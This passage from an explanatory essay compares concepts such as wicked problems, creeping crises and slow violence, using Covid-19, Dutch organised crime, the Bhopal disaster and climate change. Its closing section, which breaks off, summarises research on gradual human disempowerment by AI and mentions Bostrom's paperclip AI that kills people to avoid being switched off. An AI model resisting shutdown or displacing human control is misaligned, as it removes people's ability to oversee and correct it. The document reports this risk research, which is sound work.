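The most recent large review of this literature replaces the label with a profile. Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco examined 25 influential ways of classifying problems, and they summarise the results in TNO's *Beyond ‘wicked problems’* (2026), published by a Dutch research organisation. They found the same basic distinction again and again. Some of the difficulty comes from the system, such as feedback and delayed effects, and some comes from people, who differ in values, interests, knowledge and power. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) illustrates the four combinations with tasks from the Covid-19 pandemic:

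| | People mostly agree | People disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable system | Delivering food to vulnerable people during lockdown | Setting rules for remote work |
| Complex system | Allocating hospital resources | Dealing with the pandemic's effects on mental health |

The combinations call for different methods. Modelling helps with hospital beds, while rules on remote work need negotiation. Only the bottom right-hand case needs both, and it is the closest to what Rittel and Webber meant by a wicked problem. Street crime usually belongs there too, unless it is the work of a single burglar on one street.

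The profile is a clear improvement on a yes-or-no label because a government can use it to see why a problem is hard. But the first property still applies. Before anyone can measure how complex the system is or how far people disagree, somebody has to decide where the system ends and whose disagreement counts. For poverty, that choice already favours one explanation over others.

### Chronic problems and creeping crises

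Boin and colleagues distinguish creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty because a creeping crisis is new and could still mobilise a whole society. In policy studies, a crisis is often a rare moment of attention, when almost everybody agrees that something matters. A creeping crisis has not had that moment but could. Poverty gets a steady amount of concern, and another report on it is unlikely to make a government interrupt its other work.

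Yet novelty is not one of the four features in Boin and colleagues' formal definition of a creeping crisis, and poverty could arguably have all four. The distinction between creeping crises and wicked problems therefore depends on novelty as an extra requirement, which they don't always apply. They list inequality among the chronic problems, but they also name income inequality among the things that people expect to cause a major crisis sooner or later. The two statements are compatible if inequality is a chronic condition from which a creeping crisis may grow. Their example of unrest in North Africa fits this reading, since deepening inequality was among its causes.

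Organised crime in the Netherlands is a harder case. On 18 September 2019 an assassin killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a witness testifying against the leader of a feared gang, outside his home in Amsterdam. Experts had warned for years that Dutch criminals had a major role in the global trade in synthetic drugs, that their money was corrupting public institutions and that their violence was getting worse. Gang wars had already led to a beheading and the deaths of bystanders. Politicians had not made organised crime a priority, and the day after the murder they said they were shocked.

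Boin and colleagues present this case of organised crime as a creeping crisis. It fits because the threat grew, the earlier killings were precursor events, and attention lagged until one death changed that. But organised crime also closely resembles Rittel and Webber's example of street crime. People blame weak policing, the laws that make drugs so profitable, or young recruits' lack of other prospects, and each explanation leads to a different policy. Organised crime is not new either, although its scale and brutality were in this case.

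The same case can be both a creeping crisis and a wicked problem. The first term describes the years when experts were worried and politicians were not, and the second describes what the politicians faced once they were paying attention. The politicians called for an integrated approach to crime that crosses borders, which people can support without agreeing on why the gangs are so strong.

If a threat is a creeping crisis but not a wicked problem, a government that finally pays attention may know what to do, as a hospital does when it isolates infected patients. If the problem is also wicked, people will still disagree about what to do. Monahan, who manages crises for a drug company, draws a related line between "critical" problems, which need a commander who gives orders, and wicked ones, which need another kind of leadership. Protecting other lawyers after the murder was a job for a commander,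 but deciding whether to change the drug laws called for the other kind of leadership.

### The six questions

1. What kind of thing does the term name? A gap between how things are and how somebody thinks they ought to be, which a government has to do something about. People who disagree about how things ought to be will disagree about whether the gap exists.

2. Who could foresee it? Anyone can see poverty and street crime. The hard thing to foresee is what a solution will do, because its effects pass through so many lives.

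3. How fast does it build? The term has nothing to do with speed. Poverty has no clear start, and a government never reaches a point at which it has finished with it. An organised crime wave can be wicked within a few months.

4. Why do people neglect it? Often they don't. Governments have spent heavily on poverty and crime, and the typical failure is to treat the problem as tame and settle for whatever is easiest to count, such as arrests. But the label can encourage neglect, since a minister who hears that a problem has no solution has an excuse to leave it alone.

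5. Whom does it harm? Rittel and Webber don't build any particular victim into the definition. They are more concerned with the people whom a remedy harms, such as the families in the path of the freeway, and those families may not be the ones whom the original problem was hurting.

6. What action does the term call for? Argument, in which people who see the problem differently criticise each other's proposals until a shared picture of the problem and its solution emerges. Rittel and Webber also recommend "not knowing too early which type of solution to apply". That advice suits a freeway, where a hasty decision may last for decades. It is dangerous in a creeping crisis, where the Dutch gangs were growing stronger while politicians made up their minds.

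## The Bhopal gas disaster as slow violence

Families in the path of Rittel and Webber's freeway can object at the planning meeting. Rob Nixon writes about people who are harmed by other people's decisions years later, when it is too late to object. He calls this harm slow violence. The first chapter of his book is about Bhopal, the Indian city where gas leaked from a pesticide factory in 1984 and survivors are still campaigning for medical care.

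### From structural violence to slow violence

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), Nixon defines slow violence as "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space". It happens gradually and out of sight, and people typically don't regard it as violence at all because they think of violence as an event, such as a bombing, with a date, a place and a death toll. A chemical that seeps into a town's drinking water for thirty years may kill as many people as a bomb, but there is no single moment to photograph.

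Nixon builds on structural violence, an older idea that the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung introduced. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) wrote that violence is present when some influence keeps people's physical and mental condition below what the knowledge and resources of their time would allow. He didn't count a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century as violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but he did count one in 1969, when doctors could treat the disease. Under this definition, avoidable harm counts as violence even if nobody intended it.

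Galtung called violence personal if somebody commits it and structural if nobody in particular does. A husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, while a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance is structural violence. Galtung thought structural violence was easy to miss because it hardly changes, comparing it to "tranquil waters". Its victims may come to see it as natural.

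Galtung's structural violence is static, whereas Nixon wants to account for harm that moves and grows, as when a poison passes from soil to fish and from fish to children. The harm also becomes harder to connect with its cause as the years pass. Unlike structural violence, slow violence may have had a culprit, but by the time people fall ill, the factory has closed and its managers have retired. Nixon therefore sees a problem of storytelling as well as justice, because writers have to make readers care about disasters that "star nobody".

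The geographer Thom Davies, in *Slow violence and toxic geographies* (2019), points out that the word "violence" usually implies brutality and intent, and that it will mean nothing if people stretch it to cover every injustice. Galtung's test does stretch it a long way, since almost any early death could be avoided with enough money. Bhopal is a stronger case than most. Union Carbide, the American company behind the factory, did not mean to gas the city, but leaving poisons in the ground for decades after people knew about them was a choice, whoever should have cleaned them up.

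### The night and the decades after it

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from the factory (The New Indian Express, *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice*, 2026). Thousands of people died. Nixon writes that Union Carbide had cut safety procedures and supervisory staff to reduce its losses, and that its chairman and lawyers blamed people in India. The leak itself was too sudden to be slow violence, and journalists from all over the world knew how to report such a horrifying event.

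Slow violence followed the disaster. The owners abandoned the factory but left chemicals behind. In *Slow Violence and the Gas Peedit in Neoliberal India*, Deb (2021) drew on 60 interviews with victims and activists. Deb reports that children are born with abnormalities, women have reproductive illnesses, and chemicals from the site still contaminate the soil and groundwater. Interviews are good evidence of what people suffer, but they can't show how many of these illnesses would have occurred without the factory.

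Nixon's main source is a novel, Indra Sinha's *Animal's People* (2007), set in an invented version of Bhopal some twenty years after the leak. The narrator, Animal, has walked on all fours since the poison twisted his spine when he was six. Every monsoon washes more chemicals into the wells, so the disaster that began as a gas leak continues through contaminated water. The leak itself plays a fairly small part in the story. Nixon admires the book for attacking "the illusion of the singular event", the belief that the disaster was over by morning.

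The site is still contaminated. In January 2025 the authorities moved 337 tonnes of hazardous waste from the factory to Pithampur, in the same state, and they had burned it by June, as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice* (2026). Survivors' organisations want the state's pollution board to disclose what the burning released into the air, soil and water there. They also oppose a memorial planned for contaminated land around the factory, and want experienced agencies to assess and clean the land first.

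### How many people the disaster harmed

The published figures differ widely, partly because they don't measure the same thing.

- Indian official records list 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injured people, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*.
- The New Indian Express gives at least 5,479 deaths.
- Nixon reports estimates of between 4,000 and 15,000 immediate deaths, and writes that tens of thousands of later deaths and life-threatening disabilities have been linked to the gas.
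- Some academic work puts the total number of deaths at 25,000 or more.
- About 150,000 of some 570,000 victims are still active patients, according to hospital data that Kumari (2026) reported on the Hindi news site Nai Dunia.

The last figure includes all victims who need medical care, whether or not the gas caused their illness. Somebody who was 25 on the night of the leak is now 67, and many people of that age need a doctor anyway.

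Deaths on the night of the disaster are hard to count because they came so fast, and later deaths are hard to count because they came slowly. A man who breathed the gas and died of lung disease in 2004 is counted only if somebody decides that the gas killed him. Nixon finds the same problem in accounts of war. In 2003 a New York Times editorial counted the people whom the United States killed in Vietnam "during our dozen years there". That count leaves out everyone who died after the war from Agent Orange, a defoliant contaminated with poisonous dioxin that American aircraft sprayed on the countryside. A 2002 study found that residents of one sprayed area had 135 times as much dioxin in their blood as people in Hanoi.

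### A final settlement for an unfinished harm

In March 1985 India's parliament gave the government the power to represent all victims in court. In February 1989 the government and Union Carbide settled for $470 million, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*. The Supreme Court approved the sum as a full and final settlement of all claims. Divided equally among the roughly 573,000 victims in the official records, it comes to about $820 each.

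The Bhopal settlement came a little over four years after the leak. Thyroid cancers from the 1986 explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant in Chernobyl began to appear in large numbers only after about four years. Anyone calculating a final sum for Chernobyl's victims at the same stage would have had to guess at most of the cancers. Settling early gets money to people who need it, but the court must also set compensation for illnesses that have not yet appeared.

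In 2010 the Indian government asked the Supreme Court to reopen the settlement and sought another 78.4 billion rupees (about $950 million), twice the original sum, according to DW's *India*. The court refused in March 2023. It said that only fraud could undo a settlement and that the government had not alleged any, The Wire reported. It did tell the government to spend 500 million rupees held at the central bank on pending claims. Dow, the American chemical company that bought Union Carbide in 2001, presents the ruling as the end of the legal matter in its *Government of India Curative Petition*.

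The judges had a reasonable case. Companies won't settle if the other side can come back for more twenty years later, and the government had once argued that the sum was enough. The court had ruled in 1991 that the state must make up any shortfall, so the settlement was not supposed to leave the victims short. But the victims had never controlled their own case. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023), the government had opposed private parties' attempts to reopen the settlement before it tried to do so itself. The Open University's *Bhopal 2023* reports that Rashida Bee, who leads one of the survivors' organisations, said the judges had deliberately ignored arguments that Union Carbide obtained the settlement by fraud.

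The state marks the anniversary of the leak but has not made up the shortfall in medical care for the illnesses that followed. Sharma (2026) reports in *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* that a committee found 92 per cent of posts vacant in the hospitals that treat the victims. On 3 December 2026, government offices in Bhopal closed for the anniversary, and two ministers and the mayor paid tribute to the dead.

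### Why power matters as well as pace

Bad timing could explain everything described so far. Reporters need news, courts need a final figure, and politicians need results before the next election. Nixon accepts that these pressures matter. He writes that politicians and many voters treat environmental problems as critical but not urgent, and so keep putting them off.

Pace alone does not explain the neglect of Bhopal, however, because attention also depended on who was in danger. Nixon compares Bhopal with Chernobyl, which happened less than seventeen months later and also left people ill for decades. The Western press gave Chernobyl far more sustained attention. Its fallout had reached Western Europe, and the accident suited a Cold War story about the dangers of communism, whereas editors could treat Bhopal as an Indian problem. Western Europeans did have their own safety to worry about,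 so the difference in coverage does not prove prejudice.

Nixon also argues that the people responsible can profit from delay. In a 2011 interview with Social Text, he spoke of "temporal outsourcing", by which companies leave the costs of their actions to people in the future, just as they move dirty factories to poorer countries. He said that such companies plan on people forgetting and know that, "invariably, they won't have to pay". Union Carbide did pay, so "invariably" is too strong, but the amount it paid did not rise after 1989 as illness in Bhopal continued.

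Dow also relied on distance, arguing that an Indian court had no jurisdiction over it because it does no business directly in India. Nixon writes that Union Carbide "disappeared" in the merger, and that this allowed Dow to disown a disaster caused by a company that no longer existed. That overstates the case, since Union Carbide was still a defendant in 2023. But the merger did leave survivors with another company to pursue and another argument to defeat.

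The burden of proof may be the most important of these advantages. Union Carbide withheld details of the chemicals it made in Bhopal, which made it harder to treat the people who had breathed them. After Chernobyl, people in Ukraine seeking compensation had to show their symptoms, where they had worked and for how long, while officials kept changing the rules and the boundaries of the contaminated zones. The victims had to prove what had caused their illness, although the companies and governments held most of the information.

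Victims can be right that pollution made them ill and still be unable to prove it. Suppose a village of 300 people would normally have 15 cases of cancer in ten years, and pollution raises the number to 20. Chance alone would produce 20 or more cases in about one such village in eight, so a careful scientist could not blame the pollution on that evidence, even though it had caused five of the cases. A court that demanded proof for each case would reject all 20 claims.

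### Davies's objection: out of sight to whom?

Nixon defines slow violence as happening out of sight, and Davies asks out of whose sight. Between 2016 and 2018 he did fieldwork in Freetown, a small settlement in Louisiana that former slaves founded in 1872. It lies in an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi valley with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries. Activists and some residents call the area Cancer Alley.

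A woman Davies calls Daisy had lived in Freetown for seven decades, and her trailer was within two miles of 118 large chemical storage tanks. She remembered when her family grew vegetables there, and told him that the grass no longer turned as green as it used to. Other residents had noticed that certain birds and frogs had gone and that garden plants sprouted in the wrong season. They showed him cracks around their doorframes, which they blamed on pile-driving and buried pipes. Davies often could not see these changes until somebody pointed them out. He calls this kind of knowledge "slow observation", and argues that people acquire it because slow harm gives them years to compare one spring with the next.

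Davies therefore rejects Nixon's suggestion that slow violence continues because it lacks arresting stories. Freetown has many stories, he says, but they "do not count" to the companies or the state regulator. In 2016 lawyers argued that a proposed methanol plant would harm black residents disproportionately and so break civil rights law, but the plant still got its permits. Black residents also told Davies that the companies had bought out their white neighbours but not them. If that is right, it is better evidence about power than the comparison with Chernobyl, because the two groups lived beside the same plants and breathed the same air.

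He also returns to Galtung. In the mid-twentieth century, companies bought many of the old slave plantations along the river and built chemical plants on them, next to communities descended from the slaves. Inequality determined who would live beside the pollution, which then made their lives worse.

Davies's argument changes Nixon's account of how to respond to slow violence. A good novel or photograph may help when outsiders don't know about a harm, but when officials know and disregard the people who tell them, the rules about evidence and the burden of proof need to change. Bhopal supports Davies, because its survivors have marched, gone to court and inspired a well-known novel, yet the hospital posts are still empty.

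Nixon recognized part of this. In the Social Text interview, he said the damage sinks into oblivion "at least for those who live remote from the delayed fallout", which implies that people nearby may see it. His definition leaves out that qualification.

Davies's objection also has limits. People can see that something is wrong without knowing the cause. One resident told him that everyone there knew somebody with cancer, but that is true almost everywhere. If four in ten people get cancer in their lifetime, the chance that at least one of a person's ten older relatives will get it is more than 99 per cent. Some poisons also give no warning. *(Non-)Knowledge, slow violence and latent conflicts over mine tailings*, Landherr's study of three Chilean communities affected by mining waste, found that even the people affected are not necessarily aware of it. People may also get used to a danger.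 *Latin American perspectives on slow disasters* (2025) describes how communities keep adapting to slow exposure until injustice seems normal, which is close to what Galtung meant by tranquil waters.

So it is better to ask in each case whether the harm is "out of sight" than to make that part of the definition. A smell in Louisiana is obvious to residents, while heavy metals in a Chilean river may go unnoticed until somebody tests the water.

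### Slow violence and creeping crises

Slow violence and creeping crises are easy to confuse because both build up gradually and get too little attention. They differ mainly in who is at risk and when. A creeping crisis threatens a whole society, and the worst may lie ahead. In slow violence, the harm is already happening to particular people, and it does not have to spread to anyone else.

Bhopal's groundwater could stay contaminated for another forty years. It might make several thousand more families ill without the harm ever reaching a tipping point or threatening India's government, its economy or the health of people in Delhi. An official watching for a crisis would see a steady number of patients and correctly conclude that no crisis was coming, even though the patients were still ill.

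The order of events also differs from that of a creeping crisis, in which small precursor events come before the disaster. In Bhopal the disaster came first and the slow harm followed. The years before the leak, when the company cut back on safety, look more like a creeping crisis or a gray rhino, depending on how likely a major accident was.

Slow violence and creeping crises can overlap. Davies lists antimicrobial resistance among the slow harms, and it already kills people whose drugs no longer work, while the threat to everyone else grows. But it is harder to call resistance violence, because patients, doctors and farmers all contribute to it and many of them are also at risk. In Bhopal, the people who drank the water were not the ones who made the decisions. Slow violence can also turn into a wider crisis. Nixon calls it a "threat multiplier", because people may start to fight one another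 when their land and water can no longer support them.

The choice of term affects the argument for action. Warning of a creeping crisis appeals to everyone's self-interest, since anyone might be caught in it. That is a strong argument for acting on resistant bacteria. It does not work for Bhopal, because people outside the affected districts are safe, so the case for helping there has to rest on what the victims are owed.

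### The six questions

1. What kind of thing does the term name? A harm that people are already suffering. Nobody has to forecast anything to show that it exists, but they do have to show that somebody could have prevented it or could stop it now.

2. Who could foresee it? Often the people who caused it. Union Carbide knew what its factory contained, and the residents didn't. Once the harm has begun, residents may notice it long before any official does.

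3. How fast does it build? Over years or generations, even when it starts in a single night. It may not build at all after a certain point, and simply continue.

4. Why do people neglect it? Newspapers, courts and politicians work to shorter timetables, and the people who could stop the harm seldom suffer from it. Officials may also hear about it and give the complaints no weight, as in Freetown.

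5. Whom does it harm? Mainly the poor, according to Nixon. This is a claim about the world as well as part of the term's meaning, because a rich suburb could also have poison in its water. Its residents would have a better chance of getting it tested, or of moving away.

6. What action does the term call for? Nixon wants stories that make the harm visible, and Davies wants people to believe the residents who already see it. Bhopal's survivors have more specific demands: a national medical commission to oversee their treatment, an international tender for assessing and cleaning the land, and the return of monthly pensions to more than 500 widows.

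## Climate change under four of the terms

Climate change harms particular people slowly, as the contaminated groundwater in Bhopal does, but it also threatens everyone else, so writers on quite different subjects have applied their terms to it. Wucker treats it as a gray rhino, Boin and colleagues as a creeping crisis and Nixon as slow violence. The policy researchers Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld made it their main example of a "super wicked" problem in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012).

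### Warming and the emissions gap in late 2026

From January to September 2026 the world was about 1.47°C warmer than in 1850–1900, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). The years 2015 to 2026 are set to be the twelve warmest on record. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, is adding to this year's heat. The European Union's Copernicus service puts the chance that 2026 as a whole will pass 1.5°C at over 99 per cent, according to a Chinese news article, 潘's *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (2026). 2024 is the only earlier year to have done so.

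The 1.5°C limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement applies to warming averaged over decades, so one hot year doesn't breach it. But Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which assesses governments' policies, projects that long-term warming will cross the limit around 2030.

The emissions gap, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates every year, is the difference between what countries will emit if they keep their pledges and what they could emit while meeting a temperature target. Countries emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). To get back to 1.5°C by 2100 after passing it, they would have to cut that by 45 per cent by 2035. Their pledges would cut it by 11–15 per cent.

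Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints a UNEP summary that puts the 2035 emissions gap at 16 billion tonnes, or 6 billion for staying below 2°C. The first figure would be 25 billion if UNEP still measured the gap against a scenario in which cuts began in 2020. Since those cuts didn't happen, UNEP now uses a scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before it falls. On current policies, UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 and Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7°C.

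### The gray rhino and its speed

Climate strategist Michael Barnard calls climate change "the ultimate gray rhino" in CleanTechnica's *Climate Change No Longer A Gray Rhino Risk*, citing its size, its slowness and the long record of warnings. Eunice Foote identified carbon dioxide as a greenhouse gas in the 1850s, and Svante Arrhenius calculated its warming effect quite accurately in the 1890s.

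When Barnard put this to Wucker, she disagreed. She later explained that the future effects of climate change are still a gray rhino, but that climate change is "here and accelerating", and that rhinos can be fast or slow. This matters because someone who pictures the rhino as distant will think there is time to wait.

Climate change meets Wucker's "highly probable" condition far more easily than the 2008 crisis did. Climate Action Tracker projects 1.9°C of warming in 2100 even if governments carry out every promise they have made.

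It is less clear that the danger has been neglected. Barnard writes that virtually everyone ignored it, but emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, and UNEP finds that climate policies have helped. In Wucker's terms, most governments are muddling, because they keep putting off the expensive measures.

### Small bangs and a central problem

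Boin and colleagues list climate change as a creeping crisis because its effects are scattered. They mention strangely warm summers, forest fires in Sweden, submerged islands in the Indian Ocean and declining numbers of insects, and call these "small bangs" from one central problem. A forest fire looks like a local emergency with a clear date, although warming has no clear beginning or end.

The list also shows how hard it is to identify precursor events. Insects decline because of pesticides and lost habitat as well as heat, and Sweden had forest fires before the climate warmed. A single fire is therefore poor evidence of climate change. More frequent fires would be better evidence, but local officials who deal with one fire at a time aren't well placed to see that trend.

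### What makes a problem "super wicked"

Levin and her co-authors add four features to Rittel and Webber's ten, the same four that led some scholars to call Covid-19 super wicked:

- Time is running out.
- The people who cause the problem are also the people trying to solve it.
- The central authority needed to deal with it is weak or doesn't exist.
- Policies discount the future irrationally.

None of the original ten properties of wicked problems includes a deadline. Planners who run out of money can resume work on poverty the next year, but delay makes climate change harder to limit because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Suppose a country may emit only twenty more years' worth of carbon dioxide at its present rate. If it starts now, it can stay within that budget by cutting emissions about 5 per cent a year. If it waits ten years, half the budget will be gone and it will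 have to cut about 10 per cent a year.

Climate change also differs from local planning problems because no central authority can impose a decision. A city council can decide where to put a freeway despite complaints, but countries at the UN climate talks decide by consensus. In November 2026, they failed to agree on the main political statement of COP31 in Antalya, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. Several unfinished items will go automatically onto next year's agenda, under a draft rule that Chatterjee and Kung (2026) describe in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

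"Irrationally" is the most contestable word in the list. Economists routinely give future costs less weight. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss of $1 million in fifty years counts as about $87,000 today. People can rationally defend or reject that rate. Levin and her co-authors make the narrower complaint that governments choose short-term benefits even when they accept that the long-term damage will be far greater.

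Their remedy is to bind future governments with policies that gain supporters and become hard to reverse. For example, a government that pays households for rooftop solar power creates voters who will defend the payments. Climate Action Tracker reports that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back climate policy, which supports the diagnosis. But the remedy conflicts with Rittel and Webber's advice not to settle on a type of solution too early, and a policy that is hard to reverse is also hard to correct. It seems safer to entrench a limit on emissions than a particular technology for meeting it.

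### Slow violence on low-lying islands

Nixon relies on delay and distance. He lists climate change among the slow catastrophes that are hard to turn into stories. Near the end of his book, he describes a cabinet meeting that the president of the Maldives held underwater in 2009 to make rising seas visible.

Climate change is already harming some islanders. Health Policy Watch reports a UNEP projection that 5–10 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. Seawater threatens the islands' fresh water as well as their houses, and UNEP warns that "the collapse of habitability has already begun."

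Boin and colleagues list submerged islands among the signs of a larger problem, but for the people who lived there, losing the island is itself the problem. The choice of label therefore affects whom officials listen to.

The harm from climate change is harder to classify as violence than the harm at Bhopal, where one company owned the factory. Until the 1980s or 1990s, most people who burned coal and oil did not know they were changing the climate. But Galtung's test requires only that people could have avoided the harm, not that they intended it. By that test, the case for calling it violence grows stronger with each decade of emissions after governments knew the cause, and it is strongest for the warming they could still prevent.

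### Could part of it be a black swan?

Climate change as a whole can't be a black swan for anyone who has had access to the science, because Arrhenius's calculation pointed to it more than a century ago.

Some parts of the climate could change abruptly, though. UNEP warns of irreversible changes in ice sheets, frozen soils that store carbon, ocean circulation and coral. Nobody can say when these would happen. Maloy (2024), in *Beyond Crisis and Emergency*, reports estimates for dramatic effects that range from a decade or two to more than a century. But scientists have named and modelled these changes, which makes them what Taleb calls grey swans. A true black swan would be something scientists haven't thought of, perhaps a chain of effects between two systems that they study separately.

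The observer matters here too. On 26 August 2026 a mass of glacier and rock collapsed near Nepal's border with Tibet. Chand, Kayastha and colleagues estimate in *Bhotekoshi–Trishuli Catastrophic Flood* (2026) that the collapse may have set in motion more than 142 million cubic metres of ice, rock and debris. They think the debris may have formed a dam across a river and that the dam may then have burst. By late October officials had counted about 1,500 dead and more than 5,000 missing, according to Reuters' *Nepal to get $20m from climate fund after deadly August flood* (2026).

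*Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) describes a "knowable risk" that went unmonitored for years. A risk can be knowable without being known, so the flood may well have been a black swan for a family downstream. It probably wasn't one for the government, even if no official had heard of that particular slope, because a general warning about unstable glaciers is enough to justify sirens in the valleys below them.

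### Neither a crisis nor an emergency

Maloy argues that climate change is neither a crisis nor an emergency in the strict sense. An emergency begins suddenly and requires an immediate response, as when a medic stops a patient's bleeding. A crisis is near its end, at a turning point after which things get decisively better or worse, as in the Cuban missile crisis. Climate change began gradually, and Maloy sees no such turning point within a human lifetime.

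He prefers "political epic", meaning a long collective effort with obscure origins and anticlimactic outcomes. His model is the Cold War, an epic that contained several crises. He also thinks the choice of words matters because people who declare an emergency want something that works fast, and the only fast options are forms of geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, which many of the same people dislike.

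Even if a climate tipping point counts as a turning point, Maloy argues that governments can't use it to time their decisions, because it might be ten or a hundred years away, while politics works in months, years or at most generations.

He overstates his case when he says that damage will go on for at least a generation whatever anyone does. This is true of sea level, but climate models suggest that warming would more or less stop soon after carbon dioxide emissions reached net zero, the point at which people remove as much as they emit. Reaching net zero wouldn't restore the old climate, but it would be a real change of direction, and governments can make it happen sooner.

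Most of Maloy's objection doesn't apply to the creeping crisis label, because Boin and colleagues had already stopped requiring a crisis to start suddenly or end quickly. The rest applies to their idea that attention may reach a tipping point, after which people experience the threat as a crisis. Maloy notes that national and local governments have made more than 2,000 climate emergency declarations since 2016, yet emissions have kept growing.

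Climate change still fits the definition of a creeping crisis because the response remains insufficient. But a lack of attention wasn't the only problem, and the term may lead people to expect too much to change once everyone notices.

### One flood and four remedies

The flood in Nepal tested the priorities of the governments that met in Antalya less than three months later. Each term suggests a different first step.

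| Label | What the flood is | First priority |
|---|---|---|
| Gray rhino | A danger that officials could see and left alone | Keep homes and power plants out of the path of the next flood |
| Creeping crisis | A precursor event | Monitor unstable glaciers across the Himalayas and pool the findings |
| Super wicked problem | A cost of earlier governments' delay | Pass laws to cut emissions that later governments will find hard to repeal |
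| Slow violence | Harm to people who did little to cause it | Pay them, and let them decide what they need |

The flood can be read as a precursor only if warming helped to cause it. According to The Kathmandu Post's *PM warns of growing climate risks as scientists flag more glacial disasters* (2026), Nepal's prime minister blamed climate change, and Chinese scientists warned that warming glaciers could bring more such disasters. Mountains also collapse for other reasons, and a warning about future floods doesn't establish the cause of this one. The case for compensation from high-emitting countries largely depends on whether warming contributed, but the case for sirens is the same either way.

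The priorities conflicted in Antalya. Developing countries wanted the UN's loss and damage fund, which helps poorer countries after climate disasters, to have a procedure for rapid payments. China asked for a deadline so that the next disaster wouldn't need an extraordinary board meeting, as the Nepal flood had. The European Union called such instructions "micro-managing", and the final text mentions the idea only indirectly, according to Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026). The EU also threatened to walk out unless the main statement referred to a transition away from fossil fuels, and Chatterjee and Kung blame that threat for the collapse. All three write for a group that campaigns for developing countries, so this is one side's account.

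The EU's demand was a weak version of the remedy proposed for super wicked problems. Governments had already agreed at an earlier conference to move away from fossil fuels, and emissions kept rising. Repeating that pledge would have bound nobody, whereas a national law with millions of beneficiaries might.

The fund gave Nepal $20 million, or about $330 for each of the roughly 60,000 people affected. That is less than 1 per cent of what the country needs to cover the cost of the flood. The money could instead pay for instruments on other slopes and perhaps save more lives. An official who thinks in terms of creeping crises would probably choose the instruments, and one who thinks in terms of slow violence would give the money to the families.

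The families have the better claim to this money because the fund exists to compensate for losses, while other funds pay for prevention. Those other funds have also been slow. Basu (2026), in *Green Climate Fund responds to query on seven-year delay*, describes the long delay in approving a glacier project for Nepal.

### The six questions

1. What kind of thing does the term name? Different parts of climate change: the warming still to come (gray rhino and creeping crisis), the decisions about emissions that governments face (super wicked problem) and the flooding that islanders already suffer (slow violence).

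2. Who could foresee it? Scientists, for more than a century, and governments at least since they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. The villagers below the glacier had to rely on others to watch it.

3. How fast does it build? Carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 0.7 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The collapse that such a rise may help to cause can take minutes.

4. Why do people neglect it? Olson (2016), in *Missing the Slow Train*, cites the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people react most to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. He also cites an estimate that politicians and the public overlook changes slower than 2–3 per cent a year, which would include the rise in carbon dioxide. The estimate is a rough one. It also can't explain why governments that have declared an emergency still do too little, for which the cost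 of giving up fossil fuels is a better explanation.

5. Whom does it harm? Rich people as well as poor ones. Climate Action Tracker includes more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the effects of climate change. But European governments can pay for their own repairs, while Nepal had to write to a fund.

6. What action does the term call for? The remedies work at very different speeds. Compensation can reach a family in weeks if the procedure exists, and a warning system takes a few years to build. Cuts in emissions protect people decades from now, so they can't replace sirens in a valley that may flood next summer.

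## How people could lose control to AI gradually

Coal fires harm the climate through their combined effect, though no single fire makes much difference. Some researchers think people could lose control to artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, through many decisions to let a machine do a job, each of which looks sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) sets out the best-known version of this idea.

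Older warnings describe a sudden takeover. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people so that they can't switch it off. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, people can lose control just because AI becomes better than they are at nearly every job, even if no AI rebels or seeks power.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of the paper for a machine learning conference, argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government that lets its workers starve, for example, collects less tax and can't fill its army. The claim that this need is the only reason is too strong, since many governments also pay for the care of people who will never work. But those people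 have relatives who work and vote, so their treatment doesn't show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

The process could begin in the economy. A company replaces its workers with AI because AI is cheaper, and later replaces its managers because they slow the AI down. Its rivals must do the same or lose their customers. People lose their wages and their say in what companies do.

In culture, AI comes to produce most of the articles, songs and conversation that people enjoy. Until now, ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out, because those people could no longer work or fight. If AI does the work, a movement that tells people to give up can spread.

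The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, politicians may ask it which laws to pass and let it write them. Elections would continue, but the winners would decide less and less.

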